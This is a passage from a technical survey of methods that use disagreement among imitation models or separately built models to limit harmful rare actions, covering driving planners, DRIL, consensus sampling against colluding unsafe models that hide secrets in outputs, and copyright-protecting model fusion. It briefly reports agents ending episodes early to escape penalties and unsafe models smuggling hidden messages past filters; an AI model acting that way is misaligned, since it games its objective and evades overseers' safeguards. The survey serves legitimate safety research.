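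If X were a single token, its probability of $10^{-4}$ would easily pass this test, even though people almost never write it. The mixture describes a model that spreads its uncertainty evenly over all actions. But epistemic uncertainty puts probability on the particular actions that some credible candidate predicts, and the probability of those actions can be far above the uniform level.

The thresholds used in practice are higher and can remove X. Epsilon-sampling, one of two methods that Hewitt and colleagues introduce, removes every token whose probability is at or below a fixed $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.0003$ it removes X, but also every genuine one-in-ten-thousand habit, since probability alone doesn't distinguish them. Their preferred method, eta-sampling, lowers the threshold when many continuations are plausible, using the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}$, where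 $h$ is the entropy of the model's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. With $\epsilon = 0.0009$ and an entropy of 7 nats, equivalent to about 1,100 equally likely tokens, the threshold is $2.7\times10^{-5}$, which is too low to remove X.

Token thresholds also don't limit how rare a whole text can be. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.3 each all pass, but the model would produce that sequence only about six times in a million. If truncation removes 5% of the probability at each of 256 tokens, rescaling makes any sequence that survives, however rare, about 500,000 times as probable. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to work out which kinds of sequences truncation rules out.

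## What have experiments with disagreeing imitators shown?

Most experiments with ensembles of imitators come from driving and robotics. The driving study by Filos and colleagues, in which disagreement between imitators affects which action the car takes, is the closest to the corrections described above. Most later work uses disagreement to train an imitator, predict failures or decide when to ask for help.

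### Choosing a driving plan by the worst-case model

Filos and colleagues call their method robust imitative planning. Each imitator in the ensemble reads the car's sensors and assigns a probability to any plan, meaning a sequence of future positions. The planner then searches for the plan $y$ with the highest value of

$$\text{combined}_k\big[\log q_k(y)\big] + \log p(G \mid y).$$

Here $q_k(y)$ is the probability that imitator $k$ assigns to the plan $y$, and the second term is larger when the plan ends closer to the destination $G$. The planner combines the imitators' log probabilities by taking the lowest (the worst-case rule), the average, or the highest (the best-case rule). For comparison, the researchers also ran the planner with a single imitator, which is the method from *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018).

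This objective multiplies a base probability by the exponential of a utility score, as the best policy under KL regularization does. But the planner always executes the highest-valued plan and never abstains, so the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't apply. The experiments show only whether penalizing disagreement helps in practice.

The first test used nuScenes, a public data set of real traffic in Boston and Singapore. The planner had no destinations, so it looked for the most plausible plan, and the error was the distance between that plan and the real vehicle's route. In 2,073 Boston scenes, the average error was 3.64 metres with a single imitator, 3.53 with the best-case rule, 3.39 with the averaging rule and 3.29 with the worst-case rule. The worst-case rule also reduced the error in the final position from 8.22 to 7.45 metres in Boston and from 8.91 to 8.09 in Singapore. These differences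 are several times their standard errors. However, the test didn't select plans for a utility score, and the researchers couldn't control how unfamiliar the scenes were.

They therefore built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in CARLA, a driving simulator. The imitators learned from the simulator's rule-based autopilot in one town, then drove on kinds of road that the town didn't have. A trial succeeded if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The table shows success rates in percent with standard errors. The last column combines the four tasks, weighted by their number of trials (70, 110, 40 and 50).

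| Rule | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts | All 270 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitator | 74 ± 11 | 47 ± 15 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 53 |
| Best case | 69 ± 9 | 51 ± 21 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 |
| Average | 84 ± 14 | 65 ± 23 | 97.5 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 70 |
| Worst case | 87 ± 14 | 63 ± 5 | 87.5 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 69 |

The worst-case rule failed in about 84 trials and the single imitator in about 128, so the penalty prevented roughly a third of the failures. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker. If the errors are independent, the worst-case rule beat the single imitator by 1.9 standard errors at roundabouts, and the average rule beat it by 2.1 on hills. On the other two tasks, neither rule beat it by more than about one standard error. The average and worst-case rules did not clearly differ on any task.

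The clearest difference is the gap of 36 percentage points, or about three standard errors, between the best-case and worst-case rules at roundabouts. Both rules use an ensemble, so having several imitators can't explain the gap. The best-case rule accepts a plan that only one imitator rates highly, so it can select an overestimated action. Over all 270 trials, it did no better than a single imitator.

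### Why the average rule is also a penalty

Filos and colleagues justify the average rule by Bayesian decision theory, but the rule averages log probabilities, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities rather than the posterior mean. Suppose two imitators both give plan A a probability of 0.5, while one gives plan B 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.5 for both plans, but the geometric mean is 0.5 for A and about 0.1 for B. The average log probability falls below the log of the average probability whenever the imitators disagree. If the log probabilities follow a bell curve, the difference is half their variance. The average rule's good results are therefore evidence for penalizing disagreement, and don't show that plain Bayesian averaging is enough.

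The study didn't test averaging the imitators' probabilities, but its results for the best-case rule suggest how averaging would have done. The average of five probabilities is at most the highest of them and at least a fifth of it, so their logs differ by at most about 1.6 nats. If the imitators' log probabilities for whole plans differ by much more than that, averaging ranks the plans in nearly the same order as the best-case rule and would have prevented few of the failures.

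The penalized planners still made many mistakes. The planner using the worst-case rule failed 29 of the 50 roundabout trials. Compared with a single imitator, the average rule lowered the rate of accidents and violations per kilometre from 6.87 to 0.26 on hills but raised it from 5.56 to 7.86 on abnormal turns (in the paper's units). The worst-case rule had a lower rate than the single imitator on all four tasks, though several standard errors are almost as large as the rates. In the busy town, a competing imitator that received the simulator's exact state instead of sensor readings succeeded as often as the penalized planners and had fewer infractions.

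Penalizing uncertainty only helps the planner choose among candidate plans, so some of the candidates must be good. The researchers restricted the planner to 64 typical plans taken from the autopilot's demonstrations, which made it 20 times faster. Performance didn't suffer in familiar scenes, but the fixed plans were not useful in unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting crashes and asking the driver

Filos and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could warn of a crash. For each method, they collected 50 scenes in which the car crashed and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds earlier. The variance of the ensemble's log probabilities for the chosen plan was a useful warning sign, but a single imitator's probability for its own plan was not. This fits the earlier point that one probability can't separate variation in the demonstrator's behaviour from ignorance about it.

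An adaptive version of the planner hands control to the driver when this variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from what the driver does. The threshold is set on validation data to allow a chosen rate of missed warnings. In the experiments, the simulator's autopilot acted as the driver. Success rose with more demonstrations on the tasks where the original planner had done worst. The researchers warn that the method needs many demonstrations and may forget what it learned earlier. Like the pessimistic imitator, it defers to the demonstrator when credible models disagree, but its threshold is chosen empirically, without a supporting theorem.

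### A less favourable retest

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues compared robust imitative planning with a single imitator on 100 navigation tasks in each of two simulated towns. They counted a task as an error if the car hit another car or stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out. They don't say which rule they used to combine the imitators.

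| Method | Town 1: stuck | Town 1: collision | Town 1: total | Town 2: stuck | Town 2: collision | Town 2: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 71% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Single imitator | 40% | 25% | 65% | 30% | 44% | 74% |
| Robust imitative planning | 42% | 35% | 77% | 43% | 40% | 83% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 31% | 38% |

The ensemble did worse than the single imitator in both towns, and even worse than a car that followed the single imitator's route at constant speed. In the second town, whose layout was new to the imitators, the ensemble collided slightly less often but got stuck much more often, as an overly cautious car would. Excessive caution can't explain the result in the first town, though, where collisions rose from 25% to 35%.

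The Causal Imitative Model did much better, and it had no penalty for disagreement. It used a single imitator to choose the route and a separate network to set the speed. The speed depended on two learned variables that mostly reflected whether there was a car in front and where it was. According to earlier work cited by Samsami and colleagues, imitators get stuck because they learn false correlations in the demonstrations instead of the real causes. Every imitator trained on the same demonstrations can learn the same false correlation, and the ensemble would then agree that the car should stay where it is.

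The original study used CARNOVEL, which mostly tests unfamiliar roads, while the retest by Samsami and colleagues covers interaction with other cars, including in the town where the imitators were trained. Together, the results suggest that the penalty helps when the main problem is an unfamiliar road layout, but may not help when the imitators have learned the same mistake.

Later work used the method mainly for comparison. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of data sets for testing models under changed conditions, uses two versions of the method, both with the average rule, as baselines for predicting the movement of real vehicles. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a newer driving system, objects that training several models makes deployment much more expensive.

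### Training an imitator to avoid disagreement

*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) uses disagreement during training instead. An imitator's small errors can lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger errors. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. The paper's method, DRIL, trains an ensemble of imitators on the demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to train another imitator to stay in situations where the ensemble agrees.

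For action $a$ in situation $s$, the cost is

$$C(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\pi_k(a \mid s)\big] \le \tau \\ +1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability that ensemble member $k$ gives the action. The threshold $\tau$ is a high percentile of the variances found on the demonstrations themselves, so nearly everything the demonstrator did counts as agreement. Training alternates between reducing this cost and ordinary imitation of the demonstrations.

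Since the variance is on the probability scale, this cost has the same weakness as a filter on that scale. In the earlier example of five imitators, any threshold that accepts the ordinary action also accepts the harmful action X. The ordinary imitation updates have to discourage such actions. Brantley and colleagues describe a related case where the demonstrator makes a mistake 10% of the time in one situation. The ensemble members learn this habit correctly and agree on the probabilities of both the mistake and the right action, so the disagreement cost is low for both.

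"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" also proves that DRIL's cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $3u\kappa\epsilon T$ over $T$ steps, so the bound on the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. Here $\epsilon$ is the training error, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost. $\kappa$ is small if the demonstrations cover the situations where the ensemble agrees and if the ensemble disagrees strongly about every action in all other situations. In an example with three situations and two actions, $\kappa$ is at most 12 because the ensemble has no data on one of the situations, so its probabilities there are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12.

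The guarantee becomes much weaker when there are many possible actions. Suppose the imitator can reach a situation that the demonstrator never visits, and some action there has a probability below 0.0005 under every ensemble member. The variance for that action is then below $6.25 \times 10^{-8}$, so $\kappa$ is at least 16 million. The bound improves on ordinary imitation only if $\kappa$ is smaller than roughly the number of steps, so it is not useful for a realistic system with many rare actions.

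In the 2020 experiments, the demonstrators were trained agents, not people. DRIL outperformed ordinary imitation on most of six Atari games and often matched the demonstrator after only a few demonstrations. It did about as well as ordinary imitation on most of six continuous-control tasks, such as simulated walking.

### Retests of the disagreement cost

In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) gave several methods the same tuning budget and trained each five times on four simulated robots. DRIL scored lower than ordinary imitation on three of them: 414 against 629 for a four-legged robot, 762 against 1,006 for a hopping robot, and −1,416 against 509 for a running one. On the fourth, a two-legged walker, it scored higher, with 591 against 220. But they used dropout instead of a true ensemble and left out the alternating imitation updates, which Brantley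 and colleagues consider essential. The retest therefore shows that the disagreement penalty is a poor guide by itself, but not that the full method fails.

The form of the penalty can also produce unwanted behaviour. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (2024) describes a test that penalized the agent in proportion to the ensemble's uncertainty and never gave it a positive reward. An agent can then avoid further penalties by ending the episode early. The paper's method instead rewards the agent when uncertainty is below its recent average and penalizes it when uncertainty is above. This reduces the incentive to stop early and makes the reward change gradually rather than jump at a threshold.

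*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) applies the full method to a racing game and describes in detail what happens during training. The agent sees only images and controls steering, throttle and brake. The ensemble had five imitators. The demonstrations came either from an agent whose commands often had to be clipped to the allowed range or from one that could produce only allowed commands.

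The table shows average scores over 100 tracks. An average of 900 conventionally counts as solving the game. The researchers trained two types of imitator, which represent the range of possible commands differently, and each entry shows the score of the better one.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary imitation | DRIL, best point in training | DRIL, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, clipped commands | 216 | 348 | 143 |
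| 20 runs, clipped commands | 758 | 802 | 241 |
| 1 run, allowed commands only | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20 runs, allowed commands only | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With one demonstration, DRIL improved on ordinary imitation by 61% and 112% at its best point in training, but most of the gain had disappeared by the end. With 20 demonstrations, its final scores were about a third of ordinary imitation's. The researchers found the best point by looking at the true game score, which a developer without a reliable score couldn't do. They also trained each configuration only once, so the differences could partly reflect luck.

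With one of the two types of imitator, the ensemble's members often agreed even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the reward stayed close to +1 and provided little information about which actions were better. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward didn't prevent the decline.

Part of the problem may be how the study measured disagreement. For continuous commands, it used $a^\top \Sigma\, a$, where $a$ is the vector of steering and throttle commands and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the ensemble's predictions. This is zero whenever both commands are zero, so a car that coasts straight ahead always counts as agreeing with the ensemble, even if the five imitators all predict something different.

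### Asking for help when imitators disagree

Other systems use disagreement to decide when to consult the demonstrator, rather than to change the imitator's actions. They build on DAgger, which repeatedly runs the imitator, has the demonstrator say what to do in the situations it reached, and retrains on the answers. In 2018, Menda and colleagues introduced EnsembleDAgger, which consults the demonstrator when an ensemble's predictions vary too much. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes a successor, ConformalDAgger, that recalibrates its uncertainty estimates as it runs.

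In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) asked the demonstrator only about the situations where the imitator's predictions varied most, using dropout instead of an ensemble to measure the variation. On a simulated running robot, they needed as little as 10% of DAgger's questions to reach similar performance, although neither method matched the demonstrator. In a racing game, asking about the 20% of situations where predictions varied most produced a successful lap in all five runs, compared with two of five when they chose the 20% at random.

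The imitator also made confident mistakes. If all versions of the model choose the same wrong action, the system doesn't ask for help, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake and repeats it in the next round. When the researchers started with no demonstrations, 30 of 50 rounds failed in similar ways, which they think may be an example of this cycle.

### Recent tests on robots

Since 2025, researchers have tested similar signals on vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Römer and colleagues that used disagreement within an ensemble to decide which new demonstrations to collect. The disagreement score tracked task success better than six alternatives, and the robot needed at least 22% fewer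 demonstrations than with other selection strategies.

Keller and colleagues then tested whether an ensemble was necessary. With a single model, they measured how far its internal representation of the current situation was from those of the training demonstrations. This distance worked about as well as a two-model ensemble for ranking tasks by failure rate, choosing new demonstrations and deciding when to hand over to a stronger model, and was up to 50 times faster to compute. They found that the benchmark mainly measures how well a method recognizes tasks that the demonstrations cover poorly, and does little to measure how well it distinguishes situations within one task.

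This matters for selection because their score depends only on the situation, so it can't compare candidate actions in the same situation. If that score performs as well as an ensemble, the test doesn't show that ensemble disagreement can identify the one overestimated action among several reasonable ones, which a selector must do.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four randomly altered copies of a robot model and scored uncertainty by how far the copies' actions differed from one another and from the original's. Their main measure of accuracy is the chance that a failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.961 after a change in the spatial arrangement of objects, but 0.640 on another set of tasks with moved objects, where the robot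 failed 79% of the time. The copies were used only to flag failures, and the original model chose every action.

Disagreement can also predict failure in systems that don't learn by imitation. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated cars by having them drive among copies of themselves. The cars with the highest epistemic uncertainty failed 14.8 times as often as those with the lowest. *CARIL* (Delavari, Khalil and Kwon, 2025) instead compares two outputs of a single imitator, a steering angle and a set of probabilities for ranges of angles. It corrects the steering when the two conflict, which improved the accuracy of the car's path by up to 50%. But both outputs depend on the same image encoder, so an error in the encoder can make both wrong.

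All of these tests involve games, cars or robots. Brantley and colleagues suggested in 2020 that their disagreement penalty could be used to fine-tune language models, but didn't try it.

### How to measure the remaining overestimation

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how much the imitator overestimates the actions that the selector chooses. These experiments instead measure success rates, distances from a recorded route, game scores and how well disagreement predicts failure. A penalized planner may crash less often because it avoids overestimated plans, or because its plans are smoother or slower. Even a planner that never crashes in 50 trials could choose an action 100,000 times as often as the demonstrator would, if that action is rare enough.

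Researchers could measure the overestimation directly in some of the same environments. The Atari and racing demonstrators are trained agents, and many such agents compute an explicit probability for each action. An experimenter could train an ensemble on an agent's demonstrations, let a quantilizer choose actions using each rule, and divide the rule's estimate for each chosen action by the agent's true probability. Repeating this with smaller values of $q$ would show whether the penalty still works as selection becomes stricter. The experimenter could read even a one-in-a-billion probability from the agent's output, without waiting for the agent to take that action. The test isn't possible with human demonstrators because their probabilities for rare actions can't be read this way.

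## Can agreement among separately built models replace a confidence bound?

A confidence bound computed from an ensemble relies on the members disagreeing when they are wrong, but members trained on the same demonstrations may all make the same mistake. A developer could instead combine models that different teams built from different data, and use only outputs that several of them would plausibly produce. In November 2025, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir turned this idea into an algorithm called consensus sampling, which requires some of the models to be safe but doesn't require anyone to know which ones.

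### How consensus sampling works

Let $k$ be the number of models and $s$ the number that the developer is willing to assume are safe. For any output $y$, sort the models' probabilities from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)}(y) \le \dots \le p_{(k)}(y)$. Let $\bar p(y)$ be the average of all $k$, and let

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

be the average of the $s$ lowest.

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it produce an output $y$.
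2. Have every model compute the probability it gives to $y$.
3. Return $y$ with probability $g(y)/\bar p(y)$. Otherwise start again.
4. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

Step 3 is the acceptance step from the earlier procedure for sampled candidates, with $g$ as the lower bound. When $s = 1$, $g$ is the minimum. When $s = k$, the algorithm accepts every candidate, so it samples from the plain mixture of the models.

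In the earlier example, five imitators assigned the harmful action X probabilities from $10^{-8}$ to $4.9\times10^{-4}$. With $s = 3$, $g$ is $3.7\times10^{-7}$, so the algorithm accepts 0.4% of proposals of X. The same imitators assigned the ordinary action probabilities from 0.20 to 0.40, and the algorithm accepts 83% of those proposals.

### Why the risk is limited

A single round proposes $y$ with probability $\bar p(y)$ and accepts it with probability $g(y)/\bar p(y)$, so it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so the algorithm's total probability of returning $y$, written $C(y)$, is at most $R\,g(y)$.

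Now take any group $S$ of $s$ models. The $s$ lowest probabilities for $y$ can't add up to more than the probabilities that these particular models give, so $g(y)$ is at most the average over $S$. Adding up over a set $U$ of harmful outputs gives

$$C(U) \;\le\; R\,\sum_{y\in U} g(y) \;\le\; R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in S} p_i(U).$$

This holds for every group of $s$ models, including the $s$ safest, so the risk is at most $R$ times their average risk, however the other $k-s$ models behave. As with the quantilizer, nobody has to know what $U$ is.

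The proof also limits what an attacker who controls the other models can do. It is as if somebody drew $R$ outputs from the average of the safe models, and the attacker could only choose which one to deliver, or deliver none. With $R = 4$, the attacker has five options, so controls at most about 2.3 bits of information.

Consensus sampling has no utility score, but a selector that has one can use $g$ as its base distribution. A quantilizer then takes each action with probability at most $g(a)/q$, and its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the average expected harm of the $s$ safest imitators. With $s = 3$ and $q = 0.001$, it takes X once in 2,700 decisions, compared with once in ten when it uses the average of all five imitators and once in 100,000 when it uses their minimum.

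### How often it abstains

Let $Z$ be the sum of $g(y)$ over all outputs. Each round succeeds with probability $Z$, so the algorithm abstains with probability exactly $(1-Z)^R$. The exact probability of returning $y$ is

$$C(y) = g(y)\,\frac{1-(1-Z)^R}{Z},$$

so the factor multiplying the risk never exceeds $1/Z$, even if the algorithm keeps trying forever. The inventors proved that this trade-off is the best possible: any rule that abstains less often has a worse factor in the worst case.

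$Z$ depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the total probability on which they agree:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_y \min_{i\in S} p_i(y).$$

Suppose two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2. Both safe models give any output at least the lower of their two probabilities, so the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least that high. The third model can reduce only the lowest probability to zero. $Z$ is therefore at least half the overlap, or 0.1, and the algorithm abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$. This bound is 35% after 10 rounds and 10% after 22. If $Z$ is exactly 0.1, the risk after 22 rounds is at most 9 times the average risk of the two safe models.

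The abstention bound requires a safe majority, but the risk bound doesn't. With four models and $s = 2$, two malicious models could assign zero probability to every output the safe ones might produce. The two lowest probabilities for any output would then be zero, so the algorithm would never answer.

### Two small experiments

The inventors first tested the algorithm on 64-bit strings, with two safe sources and one unsafe source whose strings always contained a secret. One safe source was uniformly random, and the other gave each bit a 52% chance of being one. They varied the length of the secret from 1 to 16 bits and $R$ from 1 to 5, with 20,000 trials for each combination. The algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly because they are rarer under the safe sources, whereas a random string contains a one-bit secret half the time. For an 8-bit secret and $R = 5$, the formulas above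 give an unsafe output about 0.8% of the time and abstention about 6% of the time. The plain mixture would be unsafe about 34% of the time.

The second experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B and 30 short prompts. Two of the three sources sampled from it normally, and the third produced ordinary-looking images that contained a hidden number. The results with $s = 2$ were as follows.

| Method | Unsafe images | Abstention | Abstention expected if $Z = 0.5$ |
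|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 33% | 0% | – |
| Consensus sampling, $R=1$ | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=2$ | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=3$ | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Consensus sampling, $R=4$ | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The mixture's 33% follows from the design, since one source in three was unsafe. With 30 prompts, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The adversary was also deliberately simple. It put all its probability on one image, and the two normal sources gave that exact image almost no probability, so the algorithm was very unlikely to accept it. An adversary that spread its probability over more plausible images would be a harder test.

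The experiment also avoided the overlap problem because its two safe sources were the same model. Their overlap was therefore 1 and $Z$ was one half, which gives the last column. Two models from different teams would overlap less.

### The idea's origin in copyright protection

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, had already used agreement between models to prevent a different kind of error. A model that has memorized a copyrighted passage may give it far too much probability, much as an imitator does with an overestimated action. Their method splits the training data in two so that each protected work appears in only one half, then trains a model on each half. At least one of the two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, has therefore never seen any given work. The combined model is

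$$p(y) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y),\,q_2(y)\}}{\Delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(y) \le \frac{q_i(y)}{\Delta} \text{ for both models,}$$

where $\Delta$ is their overlap. Suppose each model recites its own memorized work half the time and otherwise draws from the same distribution. The overlap is then one half, and the combined model never recites either work.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that filters the outputs of a model trained on all the data. It rejects an output if the full model gives it more than $2^t$ times the probability that at least one of the half-data models does, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. They tested it on an image generator trained on a standard data set plus many copies of two extra images, with the copies making up about 2% of the training data. With $t = 500$, the filter removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied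 either image.

The formal guarantee in that test was very weak, since it allowed an image to be up to $2^{501}$ times as likely as under a model that had never seen it. The guarantee may still be meaningful for copying, because the paper estimates the chance of producing a particular image by accident at around $2^{-7680}$. But a harmful action that people take once in a billion times has a probability of about $2^{-30}$, so a factor of $2^{501}$ puts no limit on how often the model could take it.

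### Overlap in long text

If two models overlap by 0.95 at every token and this compounds independently, their overlap after 200 tokens is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. With three models and $s = 2$, the abstention bound guarantees only that $Z$ is at least 0.00002. At that value, the algorithm would need about 40,000 rounds for an even chance of answering, and its risk could be up to about 28,500 times the safe models' average risk.

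The calculation is exact if both models share 95% of their probability at each token and put the other 5% on tokens the other model never uses. Overlap can shrink much more slowly if the models differ slightly about every token. Suppose the log ratio of their probabilities varies independently from token to token, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.125. The overlap at each token is again 0.95, but over 200 tokens it is about 0.38, because the differences partly cancel out. Language models also adapt to what they have already written. Two models may prefer different punctuation, but if the first half of a text follows one convention, both are likely to continue it.

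Measurements on real models are less encouraging. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web data set and measured $\log_2(1/\Delta)$ at each token. It averaged 0.228 bits for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million, which correspond to overlaps of about 0.85 and 0.70. If the overlap were 0.85 at every token, requiring agreement at each one would leave about $2\times10^{-14}$ of the probability after 200 tokens. The larger models agreed more, but both pairs are far smaller than current models, so the results may not carry over to them.

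Models can agree on a short final answer much more easily than on a complete text, since they can reach the same answer by different reasoning. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families all gave the same final answer to 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions, and that 99.5% of those shared answers were correct. On the science test GPQA, unanimous answers were correct only 77% of the time because the models shared errors.

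### Seeking agreement token by token

Combining the models at each token and rescaling the result avoids abstention, but it can lose the protection. As with truncation, the effect of rescaling compounds across tokens. If the overlap is 0.95 at each token, a 200-token text can become 28,500 times as likely as under either model.

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, showed that a token-level rule can fail in practice. They fine-tuned two models for 50 epochs, each on its own 3,000 samples, so that both memorized their data. They then combined the models with the geometric mean at each token, one of the rules Vyas and colleagues proposed. The combined model often matched one of the two closely enough to reproduce long memorized passages.

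Their own method, CP-Fuse, tracks the whole text so far. If that text is more probable under the first model, CP-Fuse gives the second more weight, until on average the text is equally probable under both. The table shows the average length, in characters, of exact copies in the worst 5% of cases, averaged over the two data sets.

| Model | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
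| Trained on the copied text | 1,432 | 1,484 | 1,229 |
| Trained only on the other half | 44 | 37 | 24 |
| Geometric mean at each token | 279 | 252 | 34 |
| CP-Fuse | 69 | 52 | 27 |

CP-Fuse copied little more than a model that had never seen the text, with almost no loss of quality. It solved 47% of the problems on one programming benchmark, compared with 42% and 43% for the original models, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. But Abad and colleagues prove only that it balances the two models' probabilities, which is much weaker than a limit on the risk of every output. They also assume that no protected text appears in both halves of the training data. The equivalent assumption for imitators would be that no two of them overestimate the same action.

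In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of one language model on each of several data sets. They combine the copies at each token, using either the rescaled minimum or a rule that keeps only changes from the original model that every copy made. They then train a new model on the combined model's answers, so the final system runs only one model. In their tests, this kept the skill the data sets were meant to teach and reduced unsafe medical advice. However, the new model is also an imitator and could overestimate some actions itself.

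Another way to get more overlap is to give all the models a common target. The original work on consensus sampling suggests using the distribution of a small model that is probably too weak to hide anything harmful, and letting larger models provide short hints or check its answers. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a small trusted model in a related way. It mixes the trusted model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model and limits the KL divergence from the trusted model over the whole text. Any of this divergence budget left over at easy tokens carries forward to later ones. The method removed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, and it took about 1.1 times as long to run when the trusted model was much smaller than the other.

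They also compared probabilities one byte at a time so that the method works for separately built models, which often divide text into different tokens. But their guarantee requires knowing in advance which model is safe. The guarantee also takes the form of a KL budget, and the agents in the Mixtral experiment adopted a new strategy within such a budget.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer. It runs the same $R$ rounds but remembers the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it keeps up to $s$ of those outputs, choosing the ones that were most likely to be accepted. For each one, it adds up the $k-s$ highest probabilities that any models gave, and it returns the output with the largest total. The risk bound gains a term:

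$$C(U) \;\le\; R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that this final step returns something harmful.

The extra term is proportional to $(1-Z)^R$, the probability that ordinary consensus sampling abstains. The paper treats the term as negligible because this probability shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows, but it averaged 72% in the paper's main test. The bound is then close to $R\,\mu(U) + 0.72\,\rho(U)$, and the theorem does not guarantee that $\rho(U)$ is small. With three models and $s = 2$, the final step ranks the remaining outputs by the highest probability any one model gives them, so one overconfident model can decide the result.

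The experiments used simulated probability distributions based on language-model outputs and recorded which kind of model had produced each answer. Subtracting the reported rates from 100% gives the share that came from unsafe models.

| Test | Consensus sampling: safe model | Consensus sampling: unsafe model | Consensus sampling: abstained | Reliable version: safe model | Reliable version: unsafe model |
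|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The reliable version gave far more answers from safe models, but it also roughly doubled the share of requests answered by an unsafe model, both in the main test and under collusion. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to abstain. If a demonstrator can step in, abstaining is much better than answering from an unsafe model. The numbers don't measure harm directly, since an unsafe model can propose a harmless output that the safe models would also have produced.

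### What each guarantee assumes

A confidence bound and a consensus rule can use the same arithmetic, since both replace the average probability with a lower one. But a valid confidence bound guarantees safety relative to the demonstrator, while the consensus guarantee is relative only to the safest models in the group. With $s = 3$, the five imitators still give X 370 times the probability the human gives it, even though the theorem holds.

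Using the minimum as a confidence bound requires at least one imitator to assign each action a low enough probability, though it can be a different imitator for each action. The consensus guarantee instead requires $s$ models with a low total risk, but it doesn't need a prior, a posterior or the assumption that the models' disagreement reflects their uncertainty. The models don't even need to have learned from the same demonstrator, as long as their outputs overlap.

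A malicious model can't raise the minimum, but one broken model that assigns zero to every action would make the system abstain every time. Consensus sampling with a safe majority still answers in that case, but it gives a higher estimate for actions like X.

The consensus rule can be safer than its theorem guarantees. Suppose three imitators each give a probability of $10^{-4}$ to a different harmful action and almost none to the other two. The safest two have an average risk of $10^{-4}$, so the theorem allows that much risk even with $R = 1$. But for each harmful action, the two lowest probabilities are almost zero, so the algorithm almost never returns any of the three. Separately built models are more likely to make different errors, but their outputs are also likely to overlap less, which makes the algorithm abstain more often.

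A developer can measure how much the models overlap by running the algorithm and counting the proposals it accepts, because each round succeeds with probability $Z$. That count gives the abstention rate and the largest factor by which the risk can grow. It doesn't show how many models are safe, because the algorithm also accepts proposals from models that share an error.

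## How much usefulness does the penalty cost?

The abstention rate is the easiest measure of lost usefulness, but it leaves out most of the ways a penalty can reduce usefulness. A system that never abstains may still reject good actions that people rarely take, end up with a weaker best candidate, or need several times the computation.

### Human time, weaker candidates and computation

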